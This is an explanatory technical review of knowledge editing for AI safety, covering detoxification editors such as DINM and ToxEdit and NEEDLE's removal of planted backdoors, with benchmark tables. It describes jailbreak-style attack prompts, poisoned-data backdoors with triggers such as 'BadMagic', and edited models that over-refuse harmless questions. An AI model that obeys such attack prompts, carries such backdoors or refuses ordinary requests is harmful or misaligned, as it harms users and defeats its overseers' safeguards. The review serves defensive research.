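# Knowledge editing as a defense: detoxifying language models and removing backdoors

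## Repairing a language model by changing a few of its weights

Knowledge editing, or model editing, corrects a language model by changing a small, chosen part of its weights, so that one behavior changes and the rest stay the same. Researchers first developed it to correct facts. If a model names the wrong head of a company, for example, an edit can fix that error without the expense of retraining the whole model. A safety edit uses the same techniques to remove a harmful behavior. It can either make a model refuse a harmful request that it used to answer, or break the link between a secret phrase and the behavior that an attacker tied to it.

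The usual alternative is alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model further on many examples to make it safe. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Both normally change weights throughout the network.

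### Inside a transformer layer

Today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. This vector is the token's hidden state. Each layer computes something from the hidden states and adds the result to them, so information from early layers stays available to later ones. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

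h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position separately, and it has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. The first matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into the vector v that the layer adds to the residual stream. Leaving out normalization and constant terms:

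k = σ(W_in h′), v = Wk

W is the MLP output matrix, which some papers label W_out or W_proj and others call the down-projection. Most editors change this matrix.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a lookup table, in which keys respond to patterns in the input and the matching values raise the probability of words likely to come next. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated the layer's whole output matrix as one such memory. If the key k is the pattern that the words "Space Needle" produce, the value v carries what the layer has stored about the Space Needle, including that it is in Seattle.

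They tested the idea on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, using 1,000 factual statements. For each statement, they recorded the hidden states of a normal run, added noise to the subject's vectors so that the model could no longer recall the fact, and repeated the noisy run while restoring one recorded state at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. This is good evidence that middle-layer MLPs take part in recalling facts, but weaker evidence that editing them will control behavior. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally tested account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over it.

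### The rank-one update

Suppose k is the pattern that the model produces in the case at hand, and v* is the output it ought to produce. The simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v* − Wk is the error of the old matrix. Multiplying it by the row vector kᵀ gives a matrix of the same shape as W. Dividing by kᵀk, the squared length of k, scales the correction so that W′k equals v*. The added matrix has rank one because all its rows are multiples of kᵀ.

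For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let k = (1, 1). The old output is Wk = (3, 4), and the desired output is v* = (5, 2). The error v* − Wk is (2, −2) and kᵀk is 2, so the correction has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The new matrix W′ has rows (2, 3) and (2, 0), and W′k = (5, 2), which equals v*.

An input at right angles to k, such as (1, −1), is unaffected by the edit, because both matrices map it to (−1, 2). The input (1, 0) overlaps with k, and its output moves from (1, 3) to (2, 2), which is half of the full correction. The output for any input x shifts by the error times (kᵀx)/(kᵀk). A question whose pattern lies close to k therefore receives most of the correction. Editors want this for rephrasings of the edited question, but not for unrelated questions.

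### The main editors

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method by Meng and colleagues, locates a fact in one MLP layer and rewrites it there. It takes k from the last token of the subject's name and searches for a v* that makes the model give the new answer. To reduce interference with other stored facts, it also replaces kᵀ in the formula above with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C is a statistic of the patterns that ordinary Wikipedia text produces.

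*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended this to MEMIT, which solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a projection that restricts the change to directions not used by a large sample of preserved facts. The old and new matrices therefore agree on those facts, as they do on the direction (1, −1) in the example.

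Other editing methods build on fine-tuning. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small helper networks that convert a fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted update. FT-L fine-tunes a single MLP layer and limits how much its weights can change. FT-M, as *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes it, computes the training loss only on the desired answer, not on the text before it. Ext-Sub, from *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), compares a normal add-on module with an "anti-expert" module that has the bad behavior, separates out the general ability the two share, and subtracts only what remains.

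An editor that works on one model may fail on another. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 factual edits to each of several models and measured how often the new answer was then more probable than the old one. This happened for 99.8% of edits on Qwen2.5-3B, 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B, and 48.9% on Phi-3, where the rate before editing was already 46.4%. They suspect that differences in layer design caused the failures. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the calculated change, and Phi-3 fuses matrices that the editing code is written to handle separately.

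### Why fact editors do not carry over to harmful requests

ROME and MEMIT need a named subject because they read k at the last token of its name. The question "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" has no such subject, since no single phrase in it stands for what the model should refuse. Attack prompts, which surround a harmful question with text meant to get the model to answer it, make the problem harder. One might promise the model a tip before the question and supply the opening words of a compliant answer after it, so that the harmful part is a sentence somewhere in a long passage.

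The outputs also differ, because a factual edit replaces one short answer with another, such as Seattle with Paris, while a refusal runs to several sentences. Whether a response is safe depends on its meaning as a whole. The rank-one update can be computed for any k and v*, but nobody has a single pair that represents "harmful request" and "refusal". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore left ROME and MEMIT out of their comparison in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. They used their detoxification benchmark, SafeEdit, to test FT-L, MEND, Ext-Sub and their own method, DINM, which picks the layer to edit by comparing whole safe and unsafe responses.

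### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) lists hostile language, refusal of selected requests and malicious code among the behaviors they have attached to triggers. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, whose users download the weights but rarely see the training data. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoored behavior appears. Editing can also plant backdoors, and those that Li, Li and colleagues (2024) planted in *BadEdit* survived later fine-tuning on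 clean data.

Some backdoors look much like facts. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical web service whose model reveals an administrator password when a special token precedes the words "The default admin password is". ROME could treat this as a false association, trace it to one layer and rewrite it so that the model outputs nothing after those words. Real backdoors often don't fit this pattern. The trigger may work in front of any request, and the response may be open-ended text instead of one fixed word, so a single k and v* will not cover it.

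### Choosing a repair by what is in hand

One harmful prompt, the model's unsafe answer and a safe answer written to replace it are enough for an edit with FT-L, MEND or DINM. SFT and DPO need a larger collection of such examples, which takes time to gather or generate. The third option leaves the weights unchanged: a classifier can screen inputs and outputs, or a standing instruction can tell the model to refuse harmful requests. These protections work only within the service that runs them, so anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without them.

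Where there are enough examples, fine-tuning is worth trying before editing. The evidence for this comes from teaching models knowledge, so it applies to refusals only by analogy. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), carefully configured fine-tuning beat specialized editing methods on free-form text in all but one comparison, and its weak results in earlier studies were probably due to poor settings. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) includes a test of training only one layer's MLP output matrix, as in FT-L but without the limit on weight changes. This improved on the untuned model in all three subject areas but did worse than ordinary SFT in each. The reasons to edit instead are having few examples and wanting a narrow change.

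Repair is easier when the trigger is known, because the repairer can add it to any number of prompts and observe the behavior. An edit can then target what the trigger changes inside the model, as in Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE method. Overwrite fine-tuning inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal responses. An operator can also remove the trigger from inputs, which is quick but misses variants of the phrase and does not protect other copies of the model.

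A user who suspects a backdoor but has neither an example nor a trigger has nothing specific to edit and no known string to filter. The user can first try to recover the trigger from the model, and Kim and colleagues point to recent methods for this. Another option is to fine-tune the model on clean data, either plainly or with an added objective. BEEAR, for instance, searches for small changes to the model's internal representation of the input that bring out unwanted responses, then trains the model to respond safely despite them. The user can also intervene while the model is generating text. CleanGen does this by replacing suspicious tokens with the help of a second model, which the user must have and be able to trust. Results for removing a backdoor without a known trigger vary a good deal between models and attacks.

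### Four tests of a repair

A repair has to work on the case that prompted it. The person checking should read the model's output, because scores can mislead. In their AlphaEdit study, Suresh and Hariharan matched the published success rates, which compare probabilities, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. They could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the released code caused this. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) documents that measured toxicity can fall simply because the output has collapsed into repetition.

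A repair also has to generalize. In the paper on MEMIT, Meng and colleagues ask whether a model edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball still says so when the question changes to "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Similarly, a model repaired to refuse a harmful request should still refuse when the question, the attack prompt, or both are different. If the repair removes a backdoor, it should also work when the trigger appears in prompts that weren't used in the repair.

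The repair should spare the model's other abilities. The edited model should not start to claim that Kobe Bryant plays baseball, and a model that has learned to refuse one request should still answer harmless ones. Damage builds up with repeated edits. When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from merely sensitive-sounding ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. A single safety repair is a far smaller intervention, but damage could build up if a team patches every new incident with another edit.

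Finally, the repair should last, since owners often train a model further after fixing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined 254 combinations of model, editor and later training, and found that factual edits generally decayed. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common technique that trains small add-on matrices, and to 24.4% after full fine-tuning. For the same number of MEMIT edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%. Anyone who expects a repaired model to be trained further therefore has to repeat the other three tests after that training.

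## Detoxifying a chat model from one harmful example

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by training one matrix on one example. Wang and colleagues named the method after the practice of monitoring a patient's nerves during surgery.

### How DINM works

The repair starts from an attack prompt X that contains a harmful question, and two responses to X, one unsafe and one safe. In one case from the SafeEdit benchmark, X puts a question about selling stolen art into a scene in which a villain explains a plan step by step. The unsafe response gives the steps, and the safe response is a refusal stating that selling stolen art is illegal.

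To choose a layer, DINM passes each response through the model, compares the hidden states after every layer, and picks the layer where they are farthest apart:

ℓ_toxic = the ℓ that maximizes ‖h_safe(ℓ) − h_unsafe(ℓ)‖₂

The MLP output matrix of that layer is the toxic region. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the method chose layer 29 in 1,147 of 1,350 test cases, layer 30 in 182 and layer 32 in 21. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, it always chose layer 32, the last one. The method doesn't use the unsafe response after this step.

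DINM then trains the toxic region and freezes all other weights. Let P be the original model's probabilities, P′ those of the model being edited, S a fixed sentence added after the query, and q an ordinary request. The loss has two parts:

L_edit = −log P′(safe response | X, S)

L_constraint = KL( P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S) )

L = c · L_edit + L_constraint

L_edit falls as the safe response to the attack prompt becomes more likely. L_constraint is a KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the answer to q and grows as those probabilities diverge. Wang and colleagues set c to 0.1 and trained for ten steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LLaMA2 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mistral.

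After the edit, the operator still has to append the sentence S to every query. S begins with "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer", continues with a request for the right response, and contains no mention of refusing.

Training code often pads texts with filler tokens to a common length. DINM pads LLaMA2's inputs on the right, and padding them on the left instead lowered average defense generalization from 86.74% to 78.34%.

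### The SafeEdit benchmark

SafeEdit covers nine categories of harm: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and political sensitivity. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each category, 540 in all. Wang and colleagues combined these questions with attack prompts from a set of 48, most of which involve a pretense, such as role play or a supposed research experiment. GPT-4 also wrote the safe responses, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the unsafe ones.

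The benchmark has 4,050 training, 2,700 validation and 1,350 test cases. Each split has its own questions and its own 15 attack prompts. The test split combines 10 questions from each of the nine categories with its 15 attack prompts. A classifier judges whether each response is safe. Wang and colleagues trained it on human-labeled responses, and it reached about 97% accuracy on held-out examples.

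Defense success is the share of safe answers to the attack prompt used for the edit. Defense generalization has four versions:

- the same harmful question with no attack prompt
- the same question in a different attack prompt
- a different harmful question in the same attack prompt
- a different question in a different attack prompt

The last is the closest to what a deployed model will face.

For each test case, the evaluation makes one edit to the original model and tests the edited model on that case's inputs. A score of 86.74% is therefore an average over 1,350 separately edited models, and it does not measure how edits accumulate in a single model.

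### Results

The table gives the main results in percent, except for fluency, which measures the variety of word sequences in the output and falls when text repeats. The question answering score is accuracy on TriviaQA, and the summarization score is word overlap with reference summaries from XSum.

| Model and method | Defense success | New question, new attack prompt | Average generalization | Fluency | Question answering | Summarization |
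|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unedited | 44.44 | 21.15 | 43.51 | 6.66 | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| FT-L | 97.70 | 38.81 | 68.12 | 6.44 | 55.71 | 22.42 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 46.81 | 58.92 | 4.14 | 55.37 | 23.55 |
| MEND | 92.88 | 30.93 | 62.47 | 5.80 | 55.27 | 22.39 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 77.54 | 86.74 | 5.28 | 53.37 | 20.22 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, unedited | 41.33 | 48.70 | 47.30 | 5.34 | 51.24 | 16.43 |
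| FT-L | 69.85 | 51.81 | 54.27 | 5.20 | 56.34 | 16.80 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 41.81 | 53.12 | 4.29 | 49.72 | 18.41 |
| MEND | 88.74 | 56.44 | 66.12 | 4.42 | 54.78 | 17.74 |
| DINM | 95.41 | 93.59 | 96.84 | 4.58 | 47.53 | 13.01 |

The averages in the table cover only the four generalization scores, as the published averages for the other methods do. The published averages for FT-L, 74.04 and 57.38, are higher because they also include defense success.

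On LLaMA2, FT-L makes the model answer the edited prompt safely slightly more often than DINM does. After an FT-L edit, the model also gives safe answers to 96.53% of new questions in the same attack prompt, but it answers safely only 47.48% of the time when the question stays the same and the attack prompt changes, compared with 77.28% for DINM. An edit can apparently tie the refusal to the wording of one attack prompt.

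DINM's side effects look modest on LLaMA2 and larger on Mistral, where the question-answering score falls by nearly 4 points and the summarization score by about a fifth. However, these measurements come from a single edit, the stolen-art case. Wang and colleagues also made three edits from randomly chosen examples and tested each resulting model on a larger set of prompts, which is closer to how someone would use the method. On new questions with new attack prompts, the three LLaMA2 models gave safe answers 79.01%, 83.21% and 87.16% of the time. The Mistral models all scored between 94% and 95.1%, but their question-answering scores ranged from 36.56% to 47.53%. The choice of example can therefore greatly affect question answering even when it has little effect on safety, so anyone with several suitable examples would do well to make a separate edit from each and compare the results.

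DINM's performance also varies between models. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later measured its average generalization at 99.40% on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 73.95% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. *Precision Knowledge Editing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found almost no effect on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where the share of successful attacks fell from 11.37% to 11.11%. But the paper's text gives different figures for the same model, 97.60% and 87.60%, so this result deserves little weight.

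### How much comes from the edit

Wang and colleagues removed parts of DINM one at a time. The averages below include defense success as well as the four generalization scores, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version | LLaMA2, average | LLaMA2, new question and attack prompt | Mistral, average | Mistral, new question and attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no suffix | 43.70 | 21.15 | 46.10 | 48.70 |
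| Suffix only | 64.75 | 55.33 | 71.64 | 74.81 |
| Edit only | 81.74 | 52.17 | 80.33 | 60.60 |
| Suffix, with edit to a random layer | 80.26 | 60.07 | 67.88 | 62.07 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 77.54 | 96.55 | 93.59 |

The suffix alone, without any change to the weights, produces about half of DINM's total gain in the average on both models. It also does better than the edit alone on new questions with new attack prompts. The edit works best on cases that share the original attack prompt. Without the suffix, the edited LLaMA2 answers 98.91% of new questions safely when they arrive in that prompt. The two parts work best together, and leaving out the suffix lowers the edited LLaMA2's safety rate in the hardest cases from 77.54% to 52.17%.

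Part of DINM's lead over FT-L probably comes from the suffix, which is part of DINM. On LLaMA2, DINM without the suffix averages 81.74%, compared with 74.04% for FT-L on the same five scores, which is about half the lead it has with the suffix. An operator who controls the prompt should try a suffix first and then check what the edit adds. A more explicit suffix, which told the model to refuse unsafe requests, raised full DINM's average on Mistral to 98.74% but lowered the model's general performance by 11.17%.

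Locating the layer matters less on LLaMA2 than on Mistral. With the suffix in place, training a random layer raises LLaMA2's average from 64.75% to 80.26%, and training the located layer adds another 8 points. Choosing the right layer therefore accounts for about a third of the edit's gain beyond the suffix.

On Mistral, editing the random layer instead of the chosen one lowers the score by 29 points and leaves the model less safe than the suffix alone does. But that random layer was the first in the network, so it is an unusually weak comparison. Edits to layers 15 and 31 averaged 76.73% and 77.57%, a loss of about 19 or 20 points. Oddly, layer 31 does hardly better than layer 15, even though it is next to the chosen layer.

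These results are good evidence that the last layer is the right one to edit in Mistral, but weaker evidence that DINM needs to search for a layer each time. Always editing layer 32 would have matched all of DINM's choices on Mistral, and always editing layer 29 would have matched 85% of them on LLaMA2. The distance formula may also favor late layers for reasons unrelated to safety, since every layer adds to the residual stream and hidden states tend to grow with depth.

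Work on an older model suggests the opposite about location. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapted MEMIT to GPT2-XL, using 1,298 innocent-looking prompts that the model tended to continue with toxic text. Because these prompts have no factual subject, they took k from the phrase that a toxicity classifier scored highest. Tracing pointed to the first six layers, but the best edit changed several randomly chosen layers. It cut toxic continuations from 62.86% to 28.61%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 78.18 to 106.06. Editing the layers that tracing had identified raised perplexity almost as much and cut toxic continuations only to 53.42%.

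Tracing was more useful for deletion, in which Das and colleagues lowered the probability of the toxic continuation without supplying a replacement. On 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.25% of continuations toxic, compared with 31.27% when they edited the same layers, and produced more coherent text. They tested only the prompts they had edited, so the experiment did not test generalization. It shows that a layer involved in producing toxic text is not necessarily the best one to edit, and that the random edits that score best on toxicity can produce degenerate text.

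### Refusing ordinary questions

A DINM edit for one category of harm also makes the model safer in others. Wang and colleagues edited on each of nine categories in turn and tested the others with inputs that had drawn unsafe answers from the unedited model. In every combination, more than 70% of answers were safe on LLaMA2 and more than 95% on Mistral. Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harmful request activate the same region of the model. A simpler possibility is that the edit makes the model more likely to refuse in general. Its answers to harmless questions support this. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models typically apologized and said they had no opinions or biases.

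L_constraint is meant to prevent this, but it has little effect. Removing it slightly raised LLaMA2's question-answering score (from 53.37% to 54.75%) and slightly lowered Mistral's (from 47.53% to 46.05%). The term protects the model's behavior on only one ordinary request, which may not be enough.

Standard benchmarks can miss the damage that detoxifying does to a model's harmless answers. Lu and colleagues added a measure called defense locality, which compares the original and edited models' answers to harmless instructions and scores their similarity in meaning out of 100. After DINM, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 3.92, LLaMA2-7B-Chat 13.55 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 66.16. Any change in content lowers the score, so a low score need not mean refusal. But the edited LLaMA3 did refuse to suggest foods for someone who was ill, and the edited LLaMA2 called a question about the differences between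 Python and JavaScript unreasonable. Yet LLaMA3's question-answering score fell only from 64.83% to 62.98%.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, ToxEdit, applies the edit only when the model's hidden states indicate a harmful request. It has three parts:

1. A detector reads the hidden state of the input's last token and classifies the request as harmful or harmless. It is a linear support vector machine, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary. Lu and colleagues trained one at each layer on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and kept the most accurate. Layers 10 to 15 worked best.
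2. ToxEdit copies the MLP output matrix at the chosen layer and trains the copy for ten steps to give a safe response to a harmful prompt. The original matrix stays as it was, so the loss needs no constraint term.
3. A router sends harmless requests through the original matrix and harmful ones through the edited copy.

A fixed safety instruction always precedes the prompt. Average generalization was 98.55% on LLaMA3, 98.68% on LLaMA2 and 97.96% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and defense locality was 95.36, 98.02 and 94.62, respectively. When Lu and colleagues removed the detector from LLaMA3, so that every request went through the edited matrix, generalization rose slightly to 99.29% but locality fell to 6.71. The edit alone is therefore about as indiscriminate as DINM's, and the detector provides nearly all of the protection for ordinary requests.

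This makes the detector's training data important. When that data contained no attack prompts, the share of safe answers to new questions in new attack prompts fell from 98.74% to 74.40%. A detector trained on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from other sources kept detoxification close to 100%, but locality dropped to about 65.

ToxEdit is the better choice for an operator who has thousands of labeled prompts, or at least several hundred good ones, and who runs the model on their own servers. It does not repair a model from one example. It also leaves the original matrix in the model, so anyone who has the weights can remove the router and restore the old behavior.

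*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) limits over-refusal by tying the edit to particular words. GPT-4 picks out the harmful terms in a request, such as "bomb", which gives a MEMIT-style editor the subject it would otherwise lack. The method then searches for a value that leads to a refusal but keeps the answer to "What is a bomb?" close to the original. Vicuna-7B scored 6.77 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, before the edit and 6.84 after it. The paper compares the method with other defenses but not with DINM, so the two methods' relative strength is unknown.

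### Whether newer methods have replaced DINM

No method from 2026 has clearly displaced DINM for teaching a model from one example to refuse requests in many different attack prompts. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (February 2026) still describes DINM as the only editor with a location procedure designed for toxicity, although this overlooks ToxEdit. *DSCD* (2025) uses DINM as its editing baseline on SafeEdit and combines it with a method that intervenes during text generation.

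Several newer weight edits address different problems. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) uses ProFS to represent weight editing. ProFS compares the model's internal states on toxic and non-toxic text and finds the main directions V in which they differ. It then replaces W with (I − VVᵀ)W, so the edited layer can no longer produce output along those directions. GLOSS, introduced in *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026), removes one set of directions shared by all layers and led to less toxic text than ProFS, SFT or DPO. These toxicity tests score how a model continues a piece of text, so a model can do well on them and still give polite, detailed instructions for selling stolen art.

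*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) targets models that obey instructions to lie or to give sexist answers. The method runs 25 questions through the model, once with a harmful instruction and once with a harmless one. It scores weights by how much more active their inputs are under the harmful instruction, then rescales the top 4% in each matrix. Across five models, the edit reduced sexist answers to such instructions from 57.9% to 24.3%. A prompt asking for fairness lowered the rate to 30.2% without the edit, and the two together lowered it to 11.9%. As with DINM, much of the reduction came from the prompt, and combining it with the edit worked best.

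Ordinary fine-tuning poses a more direct challenge. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that had become unsafe after fine-tuning on harmful examples and trained them on a single refusal for ten passes. LLaMA3-8B's compliance with harmful instructions fell from 95.5% to zero. Mistral-7B's fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, which was below its rate before the harmful training. In tests on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, scores for general knowledge and conversation hardly changed.

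The single example came from a search over 256 candidates, and the tests used harmful instructions without attack prompts. The method also restores safety training that a model once had, whereas DINM worked on Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model without such training. Even so, having only one example is no longer enough reason to choose editing over fine-tuning. If a model was safe until someone fine-tuned it, one-example fine-tuning is the first thing to try.

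## Removing a backdoor once its trigger is known

An edit that removes a backdoor needs a target, usually the trigger or at least one of its tokens, so defenders have to find it first. This is possible at least in small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a trigger token from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two architectures.

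### From locating a backdoor to editing it

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made an early attempt to edit a backdoor inside a model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, on text in which 3% of the samples contained a three-word trigger phrase followed by a highly toxic sentence. To find the backdoor, they replaced the output of one module at a time with its average and used a classifier to measure the toxicity of the model's responses to triggered prompts. Before any replacement, the classifier gave these responses an average toxicity probability of 0.29. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing the attention module in any of those layers lowered it only to 0.25 or 0.26. Replacing modules after layer 8 had little effect.

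Lamparth and Reuel then used a method called PCP ablation to replace each of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a low-rank matrix A = Σ σᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ. The aᵢ are the few directions along which the module's outputs vary most, and the σᵢ control how strongly each direction comes through. By adjusting the σᵢ, they could move the toxicity score between 0.19 and 0.07. Averaging out the same two MLPs had already lowered it to 0.12, so the low-rank matrices improved the repair only a little, and the backdoor was weak to begin with.

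As with toxic text, finding the part of a model involved in a backdoor is not enough to determine where to edit. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off features in the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter model reduced French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, but the German trigger was easier to detect than to control.

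### How NEEDLE works

NEEDLE also acts on the residual stream. It assumes that a backdoored behavior corresponds to one direction at each layer, and it prevents the edited layers from writing along that direction. The difficulty is that this direction overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so removing it outright makes the model less safe. Kim and colleagues designed the edit to leave those refusal directions alone. It needs no gradient training and has five steps:

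1. Find the backdoor direction b. The repairer runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averages the hidden states over the response tokens at each layer. Subtracting the ordinary average from the triggered one, removing any part that lies along the ordinary average, and scaling the result to length one gives b.
2. Find the refusal subspace R. This step uses 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, in which one response refuses and the other complies. The average difference gives one direction, and the main variations around that average give three more. R is the matrix with these four directions as its columns, all of length one and at right angles to each other.
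3. Keep only the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace: u = (I − RRᵀ)b.
4. Edit the attention and MLP output matrices: W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².
5. Repeat this from layer 12 up to layer 34, correcting each layer's MLP output matrix before moving to the next.

The row vector bᵀW measures how strongly W writes along b. The subtraction makes bᵀW′ exactly zero because bᵀu equals ‖u‖². It doesn't change RᵀW, so RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, because u has no component in the refusal subspace.

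Step 5 is needed because every edit changes the inputs to later layers, so the refusal component of the hidden states can drift even though each matrix keeps its own refusal component. NEEDLE measures this drift on sample responses and fits a further change to the MLP output matrix to compensate. The fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, so it has a unique solution even when there are more coefficients than observations. The added change has no component along b, so it cannot restore the backdoor.

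A two-dimensional example shows what step 4 does. Let b = (0.8, 0.6), let the refusal axis be (0, 1), and let one column of W be (1, 2). The column's component along b is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. Plain removal subtracts 2b and leaves (−0.6, 0.8). This eliminates the backdoor component but also shrinks the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. In NEEDLE, u = (0.8, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so the edit subtracts 2u/0.64 = (2.5, 0) and leaves (−1.5, 2). This eliminates the backdoor component and keeps the refusal component at 2.

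The drawback is that NEEDLE makes a larger edit, moving the column by 2.5 where plain removal moves it by 2. In general, NEEDLE's step is 1/‖u‖ times as long as plain removal's, and ‖u‖ shrinks as b approaches the refusal subspace. With b = (0.28, 0.96), NEEDLE would move the same column by about 7.9, to (−6.9, 2). If b lay entirely inside the subspace, u would be zero and the formula would fail.

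This matters most when the backdoored behavior is itself a refusal. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between b and the refusal subspace as a cosine similarity, which is 0 at right angles and 1 for a direction inside the subspace. For a backdoor that inserts text into code, it averaged 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.17 on Qwen3-4B. For one that refuses harmless requests, it averaged 0.62 and 0.86 on the same two models, respectively. At 0.86, the edit is about twice as long as plain removal. For the refusal backdoor, they therefore estimate b by placing the same ordinary response after the prompt with and without the trigger, which isolates the trigger's effect from the difference between refusing and answering.

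Protecting several refusal directions limits the increase in harmful responses when b is removed. In a test on Gemma, plain removal raised the share of harmful responses by 14.01 percentage points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced that rise to 11.62 points, and protecting four reduced it to 6.70. The full method, which adds the later correction, reduced it to 5.83, a further drop of less than a point.

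### Results on six backdoors

Kim and colleagues gave each model six backdoors, one at a time. Each backdoor paired one of three behaviors with one of two triggers. The behaviors were replying "You are stupid!", refusing harmless requests, and inserting a fake secret key into code. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" within the prompt and a statement of the current year before the prompt.

The baselines for NEEDLE were four methods based on fine-tuning. SFT used 100 ordinary prompts and responses. Overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT), the only one of the four that uses the trigger, inserted it into the same examples. CROW adds a penalty that keeps hidden states pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. BD-VAX trains several clean and deliberately backdoored variants of the model, uses their differences to choose components to suppress, and then fine-tunes.

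The table gives averages over the six backdoors. Capability loss is a relative percentage, and a negative value is an improvement. The safety column gives the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points. KL divergence measures how much the repair changes the model's output distribution on ordinary prompts.

| Model and method | ASR (%) | Capability loss (%) | Change in harmful responses | KL |
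|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unrepaired | 99.50 | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| SFT | 69.25 | −0.77 | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| OSFT | 29.42 | −0.70 | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 | −1.64 | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, unrepaired | 99.08 | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 5.00 | 0.72 | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 65.42 | −2.00 | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.58 | −1.90 | +3.44 | 0.55 |
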